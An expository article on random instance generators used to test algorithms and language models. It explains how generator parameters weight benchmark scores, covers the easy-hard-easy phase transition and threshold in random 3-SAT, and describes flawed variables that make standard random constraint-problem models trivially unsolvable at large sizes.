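# Random instance generators in AI evaluation: how generator settings and difficulty peaks can mislead capability measurements

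## What a random instance generator is and what its scores measure

A random instance generator is a computer program that produces random test problems within limits its user sets. Computer scientists have long used these programs to compare algorithms, and researchers now also use them to test language models. Each problem, such as a sum or a puzzle, is an *instance*, and the user's settings are the generator's *parameters*. The *instance distribution* is how often the generator produces each possible instance. It is easy to overlook because two generators can produce the same set of problems but differ in how often they produce each one.

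### An example: adding two numbers

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) built a very simple generator for *AI-rithmetic*. Its only parameter is a number of digits, *d*. The program draws two *d*-digit numbers uniformly at random and puts them into a fixed sentence that asks only for their sum. The team generated 100 problems for each length from 1 to 100 digits and counted an answer as correct if it matched the true sum, ignoring commas. Every model that had to add without running code scored well below 100% on long numbers.

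Now suppose someone sets the range instead of the length, and draws both numbers from 1 to 999. Short and long sums won't be evenly mixed, because 900 of those 999 numbers have three digits. About 81% of the problems will pair two three-digit numbers, and only one in 12,321 will pair two single digits. A program that first picks a length from 1 to 3 for each number, and then a number of that length, can produce the same 998,001 problems, but one in nine of the problems it draws will pair two single digits.

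*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), a collection of generated tests, describes a generator as a function of its parameters and a random seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, distinguishes a task from the distribution of instances used to test it. For example, the task of finding a path through a maze covers every possible maze, but an evaluator still has to decide which sizes to draw more often and whether to include mazes with no way out.

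### Satisfiability and constraint satisfaction

Gomes and Walsh (2006) write in *Randomness and Structure*, a handbook chapter, that some of the deepest understanding of random problems comes from Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT instance is a formula made up of *clauses* over variables that are each true or false. A clause lists some variables, each with or without a "not" in front, and holds if at least one entry is true. The problem is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some choice of values makes every clause hold at once. In *3-SAT*, every clause has exactly three entries. Here is a formula with three variables and five clauses.

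| Clause | The only values that break it |
|---|---|
| 1. not *x*, or *y*, or *z* | *x* true, *y* false, *z* false |
| 2. not *x*, or *y*, or not *z* | *x* true, *y* false, *z* true |
| 3. not *x*, or not *y*, or *z* | *x* true, *y* true, *z* false |
| 4. not *x*, or not *y*, or not *z* | *x* true, *y* true, *z* true |
| 5. *x*, or *y*, or *z* | all three false |

The right-hand column gives a quick way to solve the formula by hand. A clause is false only when all its entries are false, so exactly one combination of its three variables violates it. The five clauses rule out five of the eight possible combinations, leaving the three in which *x* is false and at least one of *y* and *z* is true. Three more clauses, each ruling out one of the remaining combinations, would make the formula unsatisfiable. This method is practical only for very small formulas. With 75 variables there are about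 4 × 10²² combinations, and each clause rules out an eighth of them, many of which other clauses also rule out.

A generator of random 3-SAT formulas has two parameters, the number of variables and the number of clauses. In the standard version, described in *The satisfiability conjecture for random k-SAT formulas* (Gamarnik, 2026), the program picks three different variables for each clause, with all triples equally likely, and decides at random whether to negate each one. The *clause density*, written α, is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. In the example, it is 5/3, or about 1.7. For large formulas, the clause density almost completely determines whether a solution exists, and the formulas that are hardest for solvers fall within a narrow range of densities.

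In a *constraint satisfaction problem*, or CSP, variables can take more than two values, and constraints forbid certain combinations. SAT is a special case in which each variable has only two values. Gomes and Walsh describe random CSPs with four parameters: the number of variables, the number of values each can take, the density of constraints between pairs of variables, and the share of value pairs that each constraint forbids. Colouring a map with three colours so that no neighbours match is a CSP. The countries are the variables, the colours are the values, and each shared border is a constraint that forbids three of the nine colour pairs.

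### One formula, given to a solver and to a language model

A *solver* is a conventional program that decides such instances. A systematic solver guesses, propagates and backtracks. On the five clauses above, it might start by guessing that *x* is true. Clause 5 then holds, and the first four clauses shrink to conditions on *y* and *z*. It then guesses that *y* is true. Only one entry in clause 3 can still make it hold, so *z* has to be true. Drawing such forced conclusions is called propagation. But with *z* true, clause 4 fails. The solver backtracks to its last guess and makes *y* false. Clause 1 then forces *z* to be true, and clause 2 fails. Both values of *y* have led to a dead end, so *x* cannot be true. With *x* false, the first four clauses hold, and guessing that *y* is true satisfies the fifth. The search took three guesses and hit two dead ends.

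Modern solvers add a good deal to this, including a way to derive a new clause from each dead end (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026, *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*), but the number of guesses is still a common measure of how hard an instance was. Solvers based on local search instead start with a value for every variable and keep changing values to repair broken clauses. They can find a solution but cannot prove that none exists.

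A language model receives the same instance as text. Zhang and colleagues placed the formula below an instruction to solve it step by step and report whether it is satisfiable, the number of guesses and dead ends, and a value for each variable if a solution exists. In *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025) tried two wordings. The first presented the formula as lists of integers, so clause 1 would become −1, 2, 3. The second presented each variable as a dish and each clause as a person with likes and dislikes, so clause 1 would become a person who is satisfied if *x* is off the menu, or if *y* or *z* is on it. Both teams used MiniSat, a conventional solver, to obtain the correct answers.

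The chance of a correct guess depends on the form of the answer. If half the formulas are satisfiable, a coin toss gets about half the yes-or-no questions right. A list of values for the variables is usually harder to guess, and anyone can check it clause by clause. But on a formula as loosely constrained as the one above, a random list still works three times in eight.

### The score as a weighted average

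Evaluators often publish a single number for a test of this kind, the share of instances that the model got right. That number is a weighted average. Let *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on be the model's accuracy at each parameter setting, and let *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on be the share of the test drawn at that setting. Then

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*a*ₖ,

where the shares add up to 1. The shares have nothing to do with the model. They come from the generator, or rather from whoever configured it. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, make the same point about AI tests in general, with the difficulty of a question in place of the parameter setting.

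The effect can be large. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small language models 16,991 multiplication problems, grouped by the number of digits in each factor. They list the accuracy of one of these models, Google's Gemma 4 E2B, on the five largest groups. The table below weights these accuracies in three ways: by each group's share of the data set, equally, and by each group's share of all possible problems in the five groups.

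| Digits in the factors | Accuracy | Share in the data set | Equal shares | All problems equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 40% | 50.3% | 20% | 0.1% |
| 2 × 3 | 18% | 18.6% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 2 × 4 | 11.6% | 6.2% | 20% | 8.3% |
| 3 × 3 | 2.6% | 18.6% | 20% | 8.3% |
| 3 × 4 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 20% | 82.6% |
| **Score** | | **24.7%** | **14.6%** | **2.0%** |

The model and its accuracies are the same in all three columns, and none of the three scores is wrong. The first score largely reflects a practical decision by Bolton and colleagues to use all the 2 × 2 problems, since only 8,100 exist, and to cap the larger groups at 3,000 or 1,000. When two models are compared, changing each group's share of the problems can even reverse their order.

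Sun and colleagues prove that if a model improves only in a range of difficulty where the test has no questions, the test can fail to detect the improvement, however often one repeats it.

The accuracy at a single setting is itself an average over all the instances the generator might draw there. Bie and colleagues found that many errors in long addition occur at "close carries", columns whose digits sum to 9 or 10, where a model carries when it should not or fails to carry when it should. With uniformly drawn digits, about a fifth of columns are close carries. If a model got one close carry in a hundred wrong, independently each time, and made no other mistakes, it would get about 96% of 20-digit sums and 82% of 100-digit sums right. (These assumptions fit some of the systems they tested better than others.) If a second generator also had "number of digits" as its parameter but used only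 the digits 0 to 4, it would never produce a close carry, and the same model would score 100% at every length.

A score therefore describes a model together with a distribution, which leaves open how far the score applies beyond the instances tested. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy over a broader population of similar ones, according to the news site ExecutiveGov. NIST observes that evaluators often average their question scores without making clear which they mean. Generated tests have an advantage because the generator defines the population exactly. A model's accuracy on a hundred random 40-digit sums estimates its accuracy on all 40-digit sums, with a standard error of about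 5 percentage points if the true accuracy is near one half, but it does not estimate accuracy on the sums that people meet in bookkeeping.

### Why evaluators generate their tests

Evaluators use random instance generators mainly to prevent models from relying on memorised answers. Language models learn from huge amounts of web text, which tends to include the questions and answers of fixed tests. A generator can produce new questions after training is over. Srivastava and colleagues put the number of possible instances above 10¹⁵ for each of their 44 tasks, far more than any practical training corpus could hold. They say this rules out recall of exact items but not familiarity with the type of problem, which they count as genuine learning.

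Lacombe, Quesnel and Sileo (2026) go further in *Reasoning Core*, calling their generated data immune to contamination. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) write that no two instances generated by *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 generators, are identical. Taken literally, this cannot hold at every setting, because small settings allow too few different instances to keep producing new ones. By default, the library's generator for prime factorisation draws numbers from 2 to 1,000, which allows at most 999 different numbers. Two digits from 1 to 9 can be paired in only 81 ways, so the 100 one-digit sums of Bie and colleagues must have included repeats.

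Generated tests also come with answers that a program can check. This is trivial for a sum, but for harder tasks Lacombe and colleagues connect their generators to theorem provers, planning programs and algebra software. They warn that some errors may remain, for instance where a problem's wording does not match its formal version.

Generators also let researchers control difficulty. Lacombe and colleagues give each generator a single difficulty setting, which adjusts features such as the depth of a proof or the number of variables. *Structural difficulty* is difficulty defined by such features, while *measured difficulty* is estimated from how often models solve the instance. The two usually rise together, but when Lacombe and colleagues raised the setting for OpenAI's GPT-5, the failure rate rose on most of the tasks, not all of them.

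Researchers on constraint problems used random instances for a different reason, which was to get large samples with relatively little bias. Gomes and Walsh recall that researchers in the early days compared many algorithms on only a limited sample of instances and may have drawn some conclusions too early. They add that random problems may lack structures that can make real problems much easier or much harder, and that the generating process may have flaws.

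### Three questions to ask of a generated test

Readers of such a test's scores can ask which instances the generator draws, what else changes with the parameter, and what people concluded from the scores. In the addition test, for example, the generator always pairs numbers of equal length, so it never produces a seven-digit number plus a two-digit one.

The digit-count setting changes more than the size of the sum. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues trace this to the model's text-splitting software, which cuts a long number into groups of three digits and leaves a shorter group at the end unless the length divides evenly. A longer sum can therefore be easier for this model. Configurations labelled "easy" and "hard" can also differ in more than one way. In the complex-number arithmetic of Stojanovski and colleagues, the hard version has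 a number range ten times as wide and raises the combined share of multiplications and divisions from 20% to 50%. A drop in accuracy between the two versions could come from either change.

Bie and colleagues conclude from the score that current models lack a reliable procedure for addition. Their evidence supports this for the models they tested when they had to reply with just the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually computed the sum with a short program.

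## Random satisfiability formulas: from easy tests to the difficulty peak

Around 1980, SAT looked easy on average. This was surprising because SAT is NP-complete, which means that a method for solving every instance in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the instance's length) would lead to similar methods for thousands of other problems. Nobody has found one. But NP-completeness concerns the worst instances, and typical ones may be easier. Allen Goldberg reported in 1979 that a version of the Davis-Putnam procedure, a systematic solver, needed only polynomial time on average for random formulas. Franco and Paull (1983), in *Probabilistic analysis of the Davis Putnam procedure for solving the satisfiability problem*, traced this result to the distribution Goldberg used, which produced formulas with so many solutions that a few random guesses would usually find one.

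### The constant-density generator

Goldberg's formulas came from what researchers now call a constant-density generator. Its parameters are the number of variables *n*, the number of clauses *m* and a probability *p*. For each clause, the generator includes each variable with probability *p* and negates each included variable with probability 1/2. Clauses therefore vary in length, with an average of *pn*.

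With 100 variables, 500 clauses and *p* = 0.2, a clause has 20 entries on average. An assignment sets every variable to true or false, and it breaks a clause only if it makes every entry in that clause false. Each variable supplies a true entry with probability *p*/2 = 0.1, so the chance that none of them does is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The expected number of broken clauses among the 500 is therefore 0.013, and an assignment picked at random satisfies the whole formula about 99% of the time.

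Lowering *p* to 0.03 reduces the average length to three entries but makes the formulas trivial in the opposite way. Each clause now has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or almost 5%, chance of having no entries, and a typical formula contains about 24 such clauses. An empty clause can't be satisfied, so a program can show that the formula has no solution by finding just one.

Franco (1984), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Algorithms for NP-complete Problems*, reports that these two tricks, blind guessing and looking for an empty clause, settle nearly all large constant-density formulas outside a vanishingly small range of *p*. With 500 clauses, guessing starts to work once the average clause length passes roughly 12, and empty clauses become common below roughly 6. Franco saw little practical meaning in the result because he thought neither trick was likely to work on SAT instances in general.

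Later versions of the generator discard any clause with fewer than two entries and draw another. *Randomly generated instances*, a page from the benchmark library SATLIB, covers this version and describes its formulas as still much easier than random 3-SAT formulas.

### The fixed-length generator

The standard 3-SAT generator instead makes every clause the same length, with three different variables drawn at random and each negated at random. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (Vorobyev, 2026) uses a version in which the same clause may appear twice. This seldom matters, because fifty variables allow 156,800 different clauses, and about 87% of formulas with 213 clauses contain no repeat.

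Both tricks now fail, because no clause can be empty and a blind guess violates each clause with probability 1/8. The guess therefore satisfies 500 clauses with probability (7/8)⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁹. In 1984, Franco concluded that this generator seemed to produce non-trivial formulas. He also wrote that random instances are hardest when about half of them have a solution, and reported experiments that put this point near four clauses per variable. The observation became widely known seven years later.

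### The easy-hard-easy pattern

In *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (1991), Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor looked for the hard instances of several NP-complete problems by varying one parameter at a time. One problem was to find a Hamilton circuit, a closed route that visits every node of a network exactly once. For each average number of links per node, they generated 20 random networks and counted the steps a backtracking program took, relative to the minimum possible. With few links, hardly any network had a circuit, and the program soon ran out of options. With many links, circuits were so plentiful that it quickly found one. The relative step count peaked in between, where the share of networks with a circuit dropped to nearly zero. Some runs there hit the step limit, so the true peak was higher than the plotted averages.

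Cheeseman and colleagues also offered an explanation for why earlier authors had found it almost always easy to colour random networks so that no neighbours match. Many nodes in such networks are irrelevant. With three colours, for instance, a node with only two neighbours can be coloured last, since a colour will always be left for it. Cheeseman and colleagues removed such nodes first and studied what remained. After these simplifications, the networks in the earlier studies usually fell well away from the transition.

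Their evidence for SAT was weaker. They found a peak in difficulty, but it faded as clauses got longer, and the only hard formulas they could make were translations of colouring problems. They suspected that their simplification rules were leaving in too many trivial formulas. The samples were also small. In the colouring experiments, they used about five networks for each estimate of how often a solution exists, and they left gaps in the transition region because filling them would have taken too much computation.

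Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, agreed that random formulas often look surprisingly easy, but produced hard ones by choosing the right distribution and parameter values. Gomes and Walsh reproduce two of their graphs, for 3-SAT formulas with 50 variables and between two and eight clauses per variable. One shows the share of formulas without a solution, and the other shows the median number of recursive calls the Davis-Putnam procedure made. The median is low when there are few clauses per variable, climbs into the thousands near the point where half the formulas are satisfiable, and then falls again.

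The pattern also appears with longer clauses. Gent and Walsh (1994), in *The SAT Phase Transition*, generated 1,000 formulas with 75 variables and four entries per clause at each of 41 densities. They counted branches, the points where a line of search reaches a dead end or a solution. The median peaked at 18,514 branches, and the hardest formula took 46,342.

The second "easy" in this pattern is relative. Gent and Walsh cite a proof that, above a density of 5.6, every resolution-based solver, including the Davis-Putnam procedure, needs time exponential in the number of variables on almost all large 3-SAT formulas. Adding clauses makes contradictions come sooner but doesn't remove this exponential growth.

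### Where the threshold lies

Random 3-SAT formulas switch from almost always satisfiable to almost never satisfiable near α = 4.27. A short calculation, which mathematicians call the first-moment method, gives an upper limit for this threshold. Fix one assignment. A random clause breaks it with probability 1/8, and the clauses are independent, so the assignment survives all *m* of them with probability (7/8)ᵐ. There are 2ⁿ assignments, which gives

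expected number of solutions = 2ⁿ(7/8)ᵐ = [2 × (7/8)^α]ⁿ.

The bracket equals 1 when α = ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19. At any higher density, the expected number of solutions shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The share of satisfiable formulas also shrinks towards zero, because each satisfiable formula has at least one solution and the share therefore can't exceed the expected number. For 100 variables, the expression gives these values.

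| Clause density α | Clauses | Expected number of solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 300 | 5 × 10¹² |
| 4.27 | 427 | 219,000 |
| 5.19 | 519 | 1 |
| 6 | 600 | 0.00002 |

In the second row, at a density of 4.27, formulas have 219,000 solutions on average, yet a large share have none. Gomes and Walsh point out that the solutions are very unevenly spread, with a few formulas having exponentially many.

This happens because solutions come in groups. In an assignment that solves a random formula at this density, a variable can switch its value without breaking anything unless it is the only true entry in some clause. Three of the seven ways to satisfy a clause have exactly one true entry, so a variable is the only true entry in 3/7 × 4.27, or about 1.8, clauses on average, and has about a 16% chance of being the only true entry in none. In a formula with 100 variables, about 16 can therefore switch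 individually. Each switch gives another solution, which usually has further neighbours, so a formula with one solution tends to have a great many. Between 4.27 and 5.19, an ever smaller share of formulas keeps the average number of solutions above one.

The expected number of satisfying assignments alone cannot locate the threshold. Gent and Walsh also generated formulas in which a third of the clauses had two entries and the rest had four. These clauses rule out an eighth of all assignments on average, as in 3-SAT, so the calculation again gives 5.19 clauses per variable, but the observed transition was at about 2.74.

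More refined arguments lowered the upper limit for 3-SAT from 5.19 to 4.506 and then 4.4898, and Vorobyev has now proved 4.268 with a computer-checked proof. The best lower limit he lists is 3.52, which comes from analysing algorithms that find solutions. The usual figure of 4.267 is a prediction from statistical physics. For decades it was uncertain whether the transition settles at a fixed density as formulas grow. Gamarnik credits Carenini with the first proof, in 2026, that it does for every clause length from three upwards, with OpenAI following shortly after. *Threshold existence for random NAE-k-SAT and random hypergraph 2-colourability* (2026) notes that Carenini's argument proves this density exists but does not identify its value.

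### Why formulas near the threshold are costly

At low densities most guesses are harmless because many solutions remain, and at high densities a wrong guess soon leads to a contradiction. Near the threshold a solver has neither advantage. Gomes and Walsh explain that fixing one variable leaves a smaller formula that otherwise looks much the same, so the solver can tell whether the formula has a solution only deep in the search. Cheeseman and colleagues saw this in their colouring program, which sometimes backtracked all the way to the start because it could not tell the many near-solutions from real ones until it had coloured almost every node.

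Solving a formula also takes longer when some variables have the same value in every solution. Gamarnik calls these variables *frozen*. If the solver guesses a frozen variable's value wrong, the remaining formula has no solution, and the solver has to establish this before it can correct the guess. Gomes and Walsh report that the share of frozen variables in random 3-SAT jumps at the threshold.

Frozen variables also help explain why the transition is so sharp. A new clause makes a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable only if all three of its variables are frozen, each at the value that makes its entry in the clause false. If half the variables are frozen, this happens with probability (1/4)³, or 1 in 64. On average, then, about 64 more clauses are enough to make the formula unsatisfiable, and probably fewer, since new clauses freeze more variables. Adding 64 clauses raises the density by 0.64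 in a formula with 100 variables, but by only 0.0064 in one with 10,000.

### The smeared transition in small formulas

In small formulas, the change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable is gradual. Larrabee and Tsuji (1992), in *Evidence for a Satisfiability Threshold for Random 3CNF Formulas*, found that as the number of variables grows, the share of satisfiable formulas rises at every density below 4.2 and falls at every density above it. Formulas with few variables are therefore sometimes unsatisfiable well below the threshold and sometimes satisfiable well above it.

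The density at which half the formulas are satisfiable also changes with formula size. Gent and Walsh report experiments in which the 3-SAT curves for different sizes cross near a density of 4.2, where about 66% of formulas are satisfiable. Smaller formulas therefore tend to reach 50% at a higher density. In a mixture of two-entry and three-entry clauses, the 50% point fell from 2.32 with 50 variables to 2.08 with 200.

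In *The SAT Phase Transition*, Gent and Walsh also cite a fitted rule for 3-SAT. The width of the transition shrinks in proportion to *n* to the power −2/3, so eight times as many variables would make it a quarter as wide. A generator set to α = 4.27 therefore does not guarantee an even split between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas when *n* is small. It does not guarantee difficulty either, since a program can check all 1,024 assignments of a ten-variable formula almost instantly. Both points matter for tests of language models that use formulas this small.

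### Very hard formulas in easy regions

The peak describes typical formulas and can mislead readers about the hardest ones. In *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, Gent and Walsh (1994) reused the constant-density generator, discarding clauses with fewer than two entries, and recorded the full spread of search effort as well as the median. They did the same for 3-SAT. The table gives the number of branches for the hardest formula they found at each of two densities, the one with the highest median and one where nearly all formulas were satisfiable.

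| Generator | Variables | Formulas per density | Hardest where the median peaks | Hardest where nearly all are satisfiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant density | 100 | 1,000 | 623 (α = 4.0) | 9,471 (α = 2.6) |
| Constant density | 150 | 1,000 | 8,982 (α = 3.8) | 981,018 (α = 2.6) |
| Constant density, better guessing rule | 250 | 5,000 | 576 (α = 3.8) | 907,614 (α = 2.6) |
| 3-SAT | 50 | 100,000 | 1,238 (α = 4.5) | 98,996 (α = 2.0) |

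The medians do not show this. For the 100-variable constant-density formulas, the median was at most nine branches at every density. Extremely hard formulas are much rarer in 3-SAT. Even the 99.99th percentile did not show the jump, so no more than about ten of the 100,000 formulas at that density could have been extreme. If only one was, a study with 1,000 formulas per density would have had about a 1% chance of including one like it.

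Gent and Walsh then examined one of these formulas, a satisfiable one with 100 variables. A simpler solver needed 350,163,776 branches to solve it. That took about a week of computing, and was more than the same solver needed for a thousand 100-variable 3-SAT formulas from the hard region combined. The solver's first guess was wrong and left an unsatisfiable formula, and searching that formula took all but one of the branches. When Gent and Walsh shuffled the clauses and renamed the variables, which leaves the underlying problem unchanged, the solver found a solution on the first branch in more than half the versions. The unsatisfiable part had a proof with only two branches, but the solver seldom found one that short.

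Gent and Walsh (1996), in *The satisfiability constraint gap*, offer an explanation for why one bad guess leads to so much extra search in this region. They counted how many values the solver could deduce for each guess it made. In constant-density formulas with 100 variables, the average was 73.5 at a density of 1.3 and 33.8 at 5.2, but only 9.8 at 2.5, close to where the worst formulas occurred. With so few deductions, the solver has to rely on guesses. The contradiction often lies in a small set of clauses, and the solver wastes effort on the many unrelated ones.

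Reporting the mean instead of the median creates a different problem, because a single formula can account for most of the mean. In their experiments with two-entry and four-entry clauses, Gent and Walsh tested 10,000 formulas at each density. The median never exceeded four branches, while the mean peaked at 854. The hardest formula took 8,370,495 branches, which alone added 837 to the mean at its density.

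Even the location of the peak can depend on the sample. In the 1996 paper, mean difficulty peaked at a density of 2.4 with 1,000 formulas per density, and at 3.6 with 100,000. The median peaked at 3.9 in the smaller sample and close to the mean's peak in the larger one. Gomes and Walsh advise experimenters to look for outliers, since a curve of medians may hide them.

### How the peak depends on the solver

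The threshold depends only on the formulas, but the difficulty peak also depends on the solver. The formula that took 350 million branches was run on a simpler solver. Gent and Walsh's fuller solver adds a rule that fixes any variable appearing only with or only without a "not", and it needed thousands of branches at most.

Researchers disagreed about how much of the difficulty would remain with a better solver. Mitchell and colleagues conjectured that hard random formulas would be hard for any reasonable algorithm, and Larrabee and Tsuji found evidence for this. Gent and Walsh similarly conjectured that the rare hard formulas in easy regions would be hard for many, and possibly all, solvers that can prove a formula unsatisfiable. With a better guessing rule, these cases still appeared, but only in larger formulas. But twelve years later, Gomes and Walsh wrote that smarter backtracking, stronger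 propagation and restarting the search can all greatly reduce the problem. This suggests that early mistakes by simple solvers explain much of the difficulty of these rare cases, whereas the peak at the threshold has persisted across a wide range of methods.

The edges of the hard region still depend on the solving method. Franco's report compares simple programs that never backtrack. One program follows forced values and otherwise guesses at random. It has a reasonable chance of solving large 3-SAT formulas up to a density of 8/3, or about 2.7 clauses per variable. Another program weighs the remaining clauses before each choice, and in experiments it had a reasonable chance up to about 3.7. A formula with three clauses per variable would therefore be in the hard region for the first program but in the easy region for the second.

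Worst-case bounds have also improved. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm, discovered by one of the company's Claude models, whose running time on any 3-SAT formula eventually grows more slowly than every exponential function of *n*, the number of variables. This refutes a long-standing hypothesis that no such algorithm exists. Because the result concerns only growth rates, it doesn't establish which solver is fastest on formulas with 50 or 500 variables.

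A simple solver can do well on random formulas of practical size. Si, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Prioritized Unit Propagation with Periodic Resetting is (Almost) All You Need*, built a basic solver that relies on propagation and restarts regularly. They ran it on the random formulas from the 2017 and 2018 SAT competitions, which the organisers had meant to be hard, and it ranked second in both years.

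## Random constraint problems that become unsolvable as they grow

A 3-SAT clause rules out only one combination of its variables' values, but a constraint in a random CSP can forbid many. A few badly placed constraints can therefore make an instance with hundreds of variables unsolvable. Gao and Culberson (2007), in *Consistency and Random Constraint Satisfaction Models*, give this as the main reason random CSPs contain shortcuts that random SAT formulas seem to lack. Most experimenters in the 1990s drew their CSPs from four standard generators. In 1997 a group of theorists proved that, at most settings, almost all large instances from these generators have no solution.

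### Models A to D

The four generators, Models A to D, share the usual four CSP parameters: the number of variables (*n*), the number of values per variable (the *domain size*, *d*), the share of variable pairs with a constraint between them (the *density*, *p*₁), and the share of value pairs that each constraint forbids (the *tightness*, *p*₂). This density is different from the clause density of SAT.

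In every model, the generator first chooses which variables to link and then which value pairs to forbid. The models differ in whether *p*₁ and *p*₂ are exact proportions or probabilities.

| | Forbids an exact share of value pairs | Forbids each value pair with a fixed probability |
|---|---|---|
| **Links an exact share of variable pairs** | Model B | Model D |
| **Links each variable pair with a fixed probability** | Model C | Model A |

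For a problem with 20 variables, ten values each, a density of 0.5 and a tightness of 0.38, Model B constrains exactly 95 of the 190 pairs of variables and forbids exactly 38 of the 100 value pairs in each constraint. In Model A, 95 and 38 are only averages. Gomes and Walsh write that experiments gave similar results with all four models, but the models differ considerably in how soon their problems become unsolvable as they grow.

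### Flawed values and flawed variables

Suppose *X* and *Y* can each take three values, and a constraint with tightness 1/3 forbids three of the nine value pairs. The generator chooses the three pairs at random, so they may all share the same value of *X*.

| | *Y* = 1 | *Y* = 2 | *Y* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***X* = 1** | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| ***X* = 2** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
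| ***X* = 3** | allowed | allowed | allowed |

If *X* is 1, no value is left for *Y*, which makes 1 a *flawed value* of *X*. The instance may still have a solution, since *X* can be 2 or 3. But *X* may have other neighbours, meaning variables that share a constraint with it. If a second neighbour rules out *X* = 2 in the same way and a third rules out *X* = 3, then *X* is a *flawed variable* and the instance has no solution. A program can establish this by checking only *X* and these three neighbours, however many other variables there are.

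Map colouring with three colours has the same tightness, but each constraint forbids only pairs of identical colours, so every colour is compatible with the other two and no value is flawed.

Achlioptas and colleagues proved in 1997 that if the tightness *p*₂ is at least 1/*d*, the share of instances with a flawed variable approaches 100% as the number of variables grows and the other settings stay fixed. In Models B and C, each constraint forbids exactly *p*₂*d*² value pairs. A value is flawed only if a constraint forbids all *d* pairs containing it, so these models cannot produce a flawed value when *p*₂ is below 1/*d*. Models A and D can produce one at any tightness above zero, because the number of forbidden pairs varies by chance.

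Achlioptas and colleagues called the standard models "asymptotically uninteresting" outside a small range of settings. They also argued that the thresholds seen in experiments were misleading, because settings that looked loosely constrained at small sizes would be overconstrained at large ones.

### Estimating how often flaws occur

The theorem concerns the limit of ever larger instances, so it leaves open whether flaws matter at 50 variables or only at 50 million. Gent, MacIntyre and colleagues (2001), in *Random Constraint Satisfaction*, derived an estimate for any size. For Model A it is

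chance of a flawed variable = 1 − (1 − [1 − (1 − *p*₂^*d*)^(*p*₁(*n*−1))]^*d*)^*n*.

The formula can be worked out in steps for an instance with 1,000 variables, ten values each, full density (every pair of variables has a constraint) and a tightness of 1/2. One neighbour rules out a given value if the constraint forbids that value with all ten of the neighbour's values, which has probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each variable has 999 neighbours, so a given value is flawed (ruled out by at least one of them) with probability 1 − (1023/1024)⁹⁹⁹, or about 62%. A variable is flawed if all ten of its values are, which has probability 0.62¹⁰, or a little under 1%. With 1,000 variables, at least one is almost certain to be flawed.

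The same steps for Model B start from a slightly smaller number. Model B forbids exactly 50 of the 100 pairs, so each forbidden pair in a row leaves fewer forbidden pairs for the rest of that row.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One neighbour rules out a given value | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 1,685 |
| At least one of 999 neighbours does so | 62.3% | 44.7% |
| All ten values of a variable are flawed | 0.88% | 0.032% |
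| At least one of 1,000 variables is flawed | 99.986% | 27.5% |

The two models differ only modestly in the first row, but taking the tenth power widens the gap to 27-fold. As a result, at this size one generator nearly always fails, while the other fails about a quarter of the time.

The estimate treats the ten values of a variable as independent, which isn't quite true for Model B, so Gent and colleagues also generated Model B instances and counted. They kept the domain size at 10 and the tightness at 1/2, and counted both at full density and with an average of 19 neighbours per variable.

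| Variables | Full density: estimate | Full density: observed | 19 neighbours: observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | under 0.0001% | 0 in 1,000,000 | 0 in 1,000 |
| 500 | 0.06% | 0.05% | 0 in 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 27.5% | 27.2% | 0 in 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 75.5% | 75.3% | not tested |
| 1,500 | 99.9% | 100% | 0 in 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 in 1,000 |
| 4,000 | 100% | 100% | 0 in 1,000 |

(The 2001 paper prints the estimate for 500 variables as ten times higher. The formula gives 0.06%, as does the first version of the study, by MacIntyre, Prosser and colleagues, in *Random Constraint Satisfaction*.)

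At full density, the generator goes from apparently sound to useless between 500 and 1,500 variables. For a variable with 19 neighbours, each value has only about a 1% chance of being flawed, so the chance that all ten values are flawed is tiny (1% to the tenth power). Gent and colleagues estimate that instances would need about 2 × 10¹⁹ variables before half of them contained a flawed variable.

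Instances with small domains are much more likely to have a flawed variable, because fewer values have to fail together. With three values per variable and a tightness of 1/3, 14% of full-density instances with 20 variables had a flawed variable, as did 99% of those with 50. With 19 neighbours per variable, the share reached 52% at 100 variables and 99% at 500.

These rates don't measure how many instances the flaws made unsolvable, because almost none would have had a solution anyway. Even with 20 variables, ten values, full density and a tightness of 1/2, the expected number of solutions is 10²⁰ × (1/2)¹⁹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The flaws make these instances easier, because a solver that might have needed a long search can stop at the first flawed variable.

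### Which published experiments were affected

MacIntyre and colleagues reviewed 42 experimental papers from the main AI and constraint programming conferences of 1994 to 1997. Only 12 included any problems with a tightness below 1/*d*, and all 12 also used tighter ones. Every paper therefore had at least some results within the theorem's range.

Most experiments avoided these flaws in practice because their instances were small or sparse. A typical instance had 20 or 50 variables with ten values each, far below the sizes at which flaws appear in the table above. Xu and Li (2006), in *Many hard examples in exact phase transitions*, point out that the theorem assumes a fixed domain size while the number of variables grows without limit. In most experiments, the domain was not very small compared with the number of variables.

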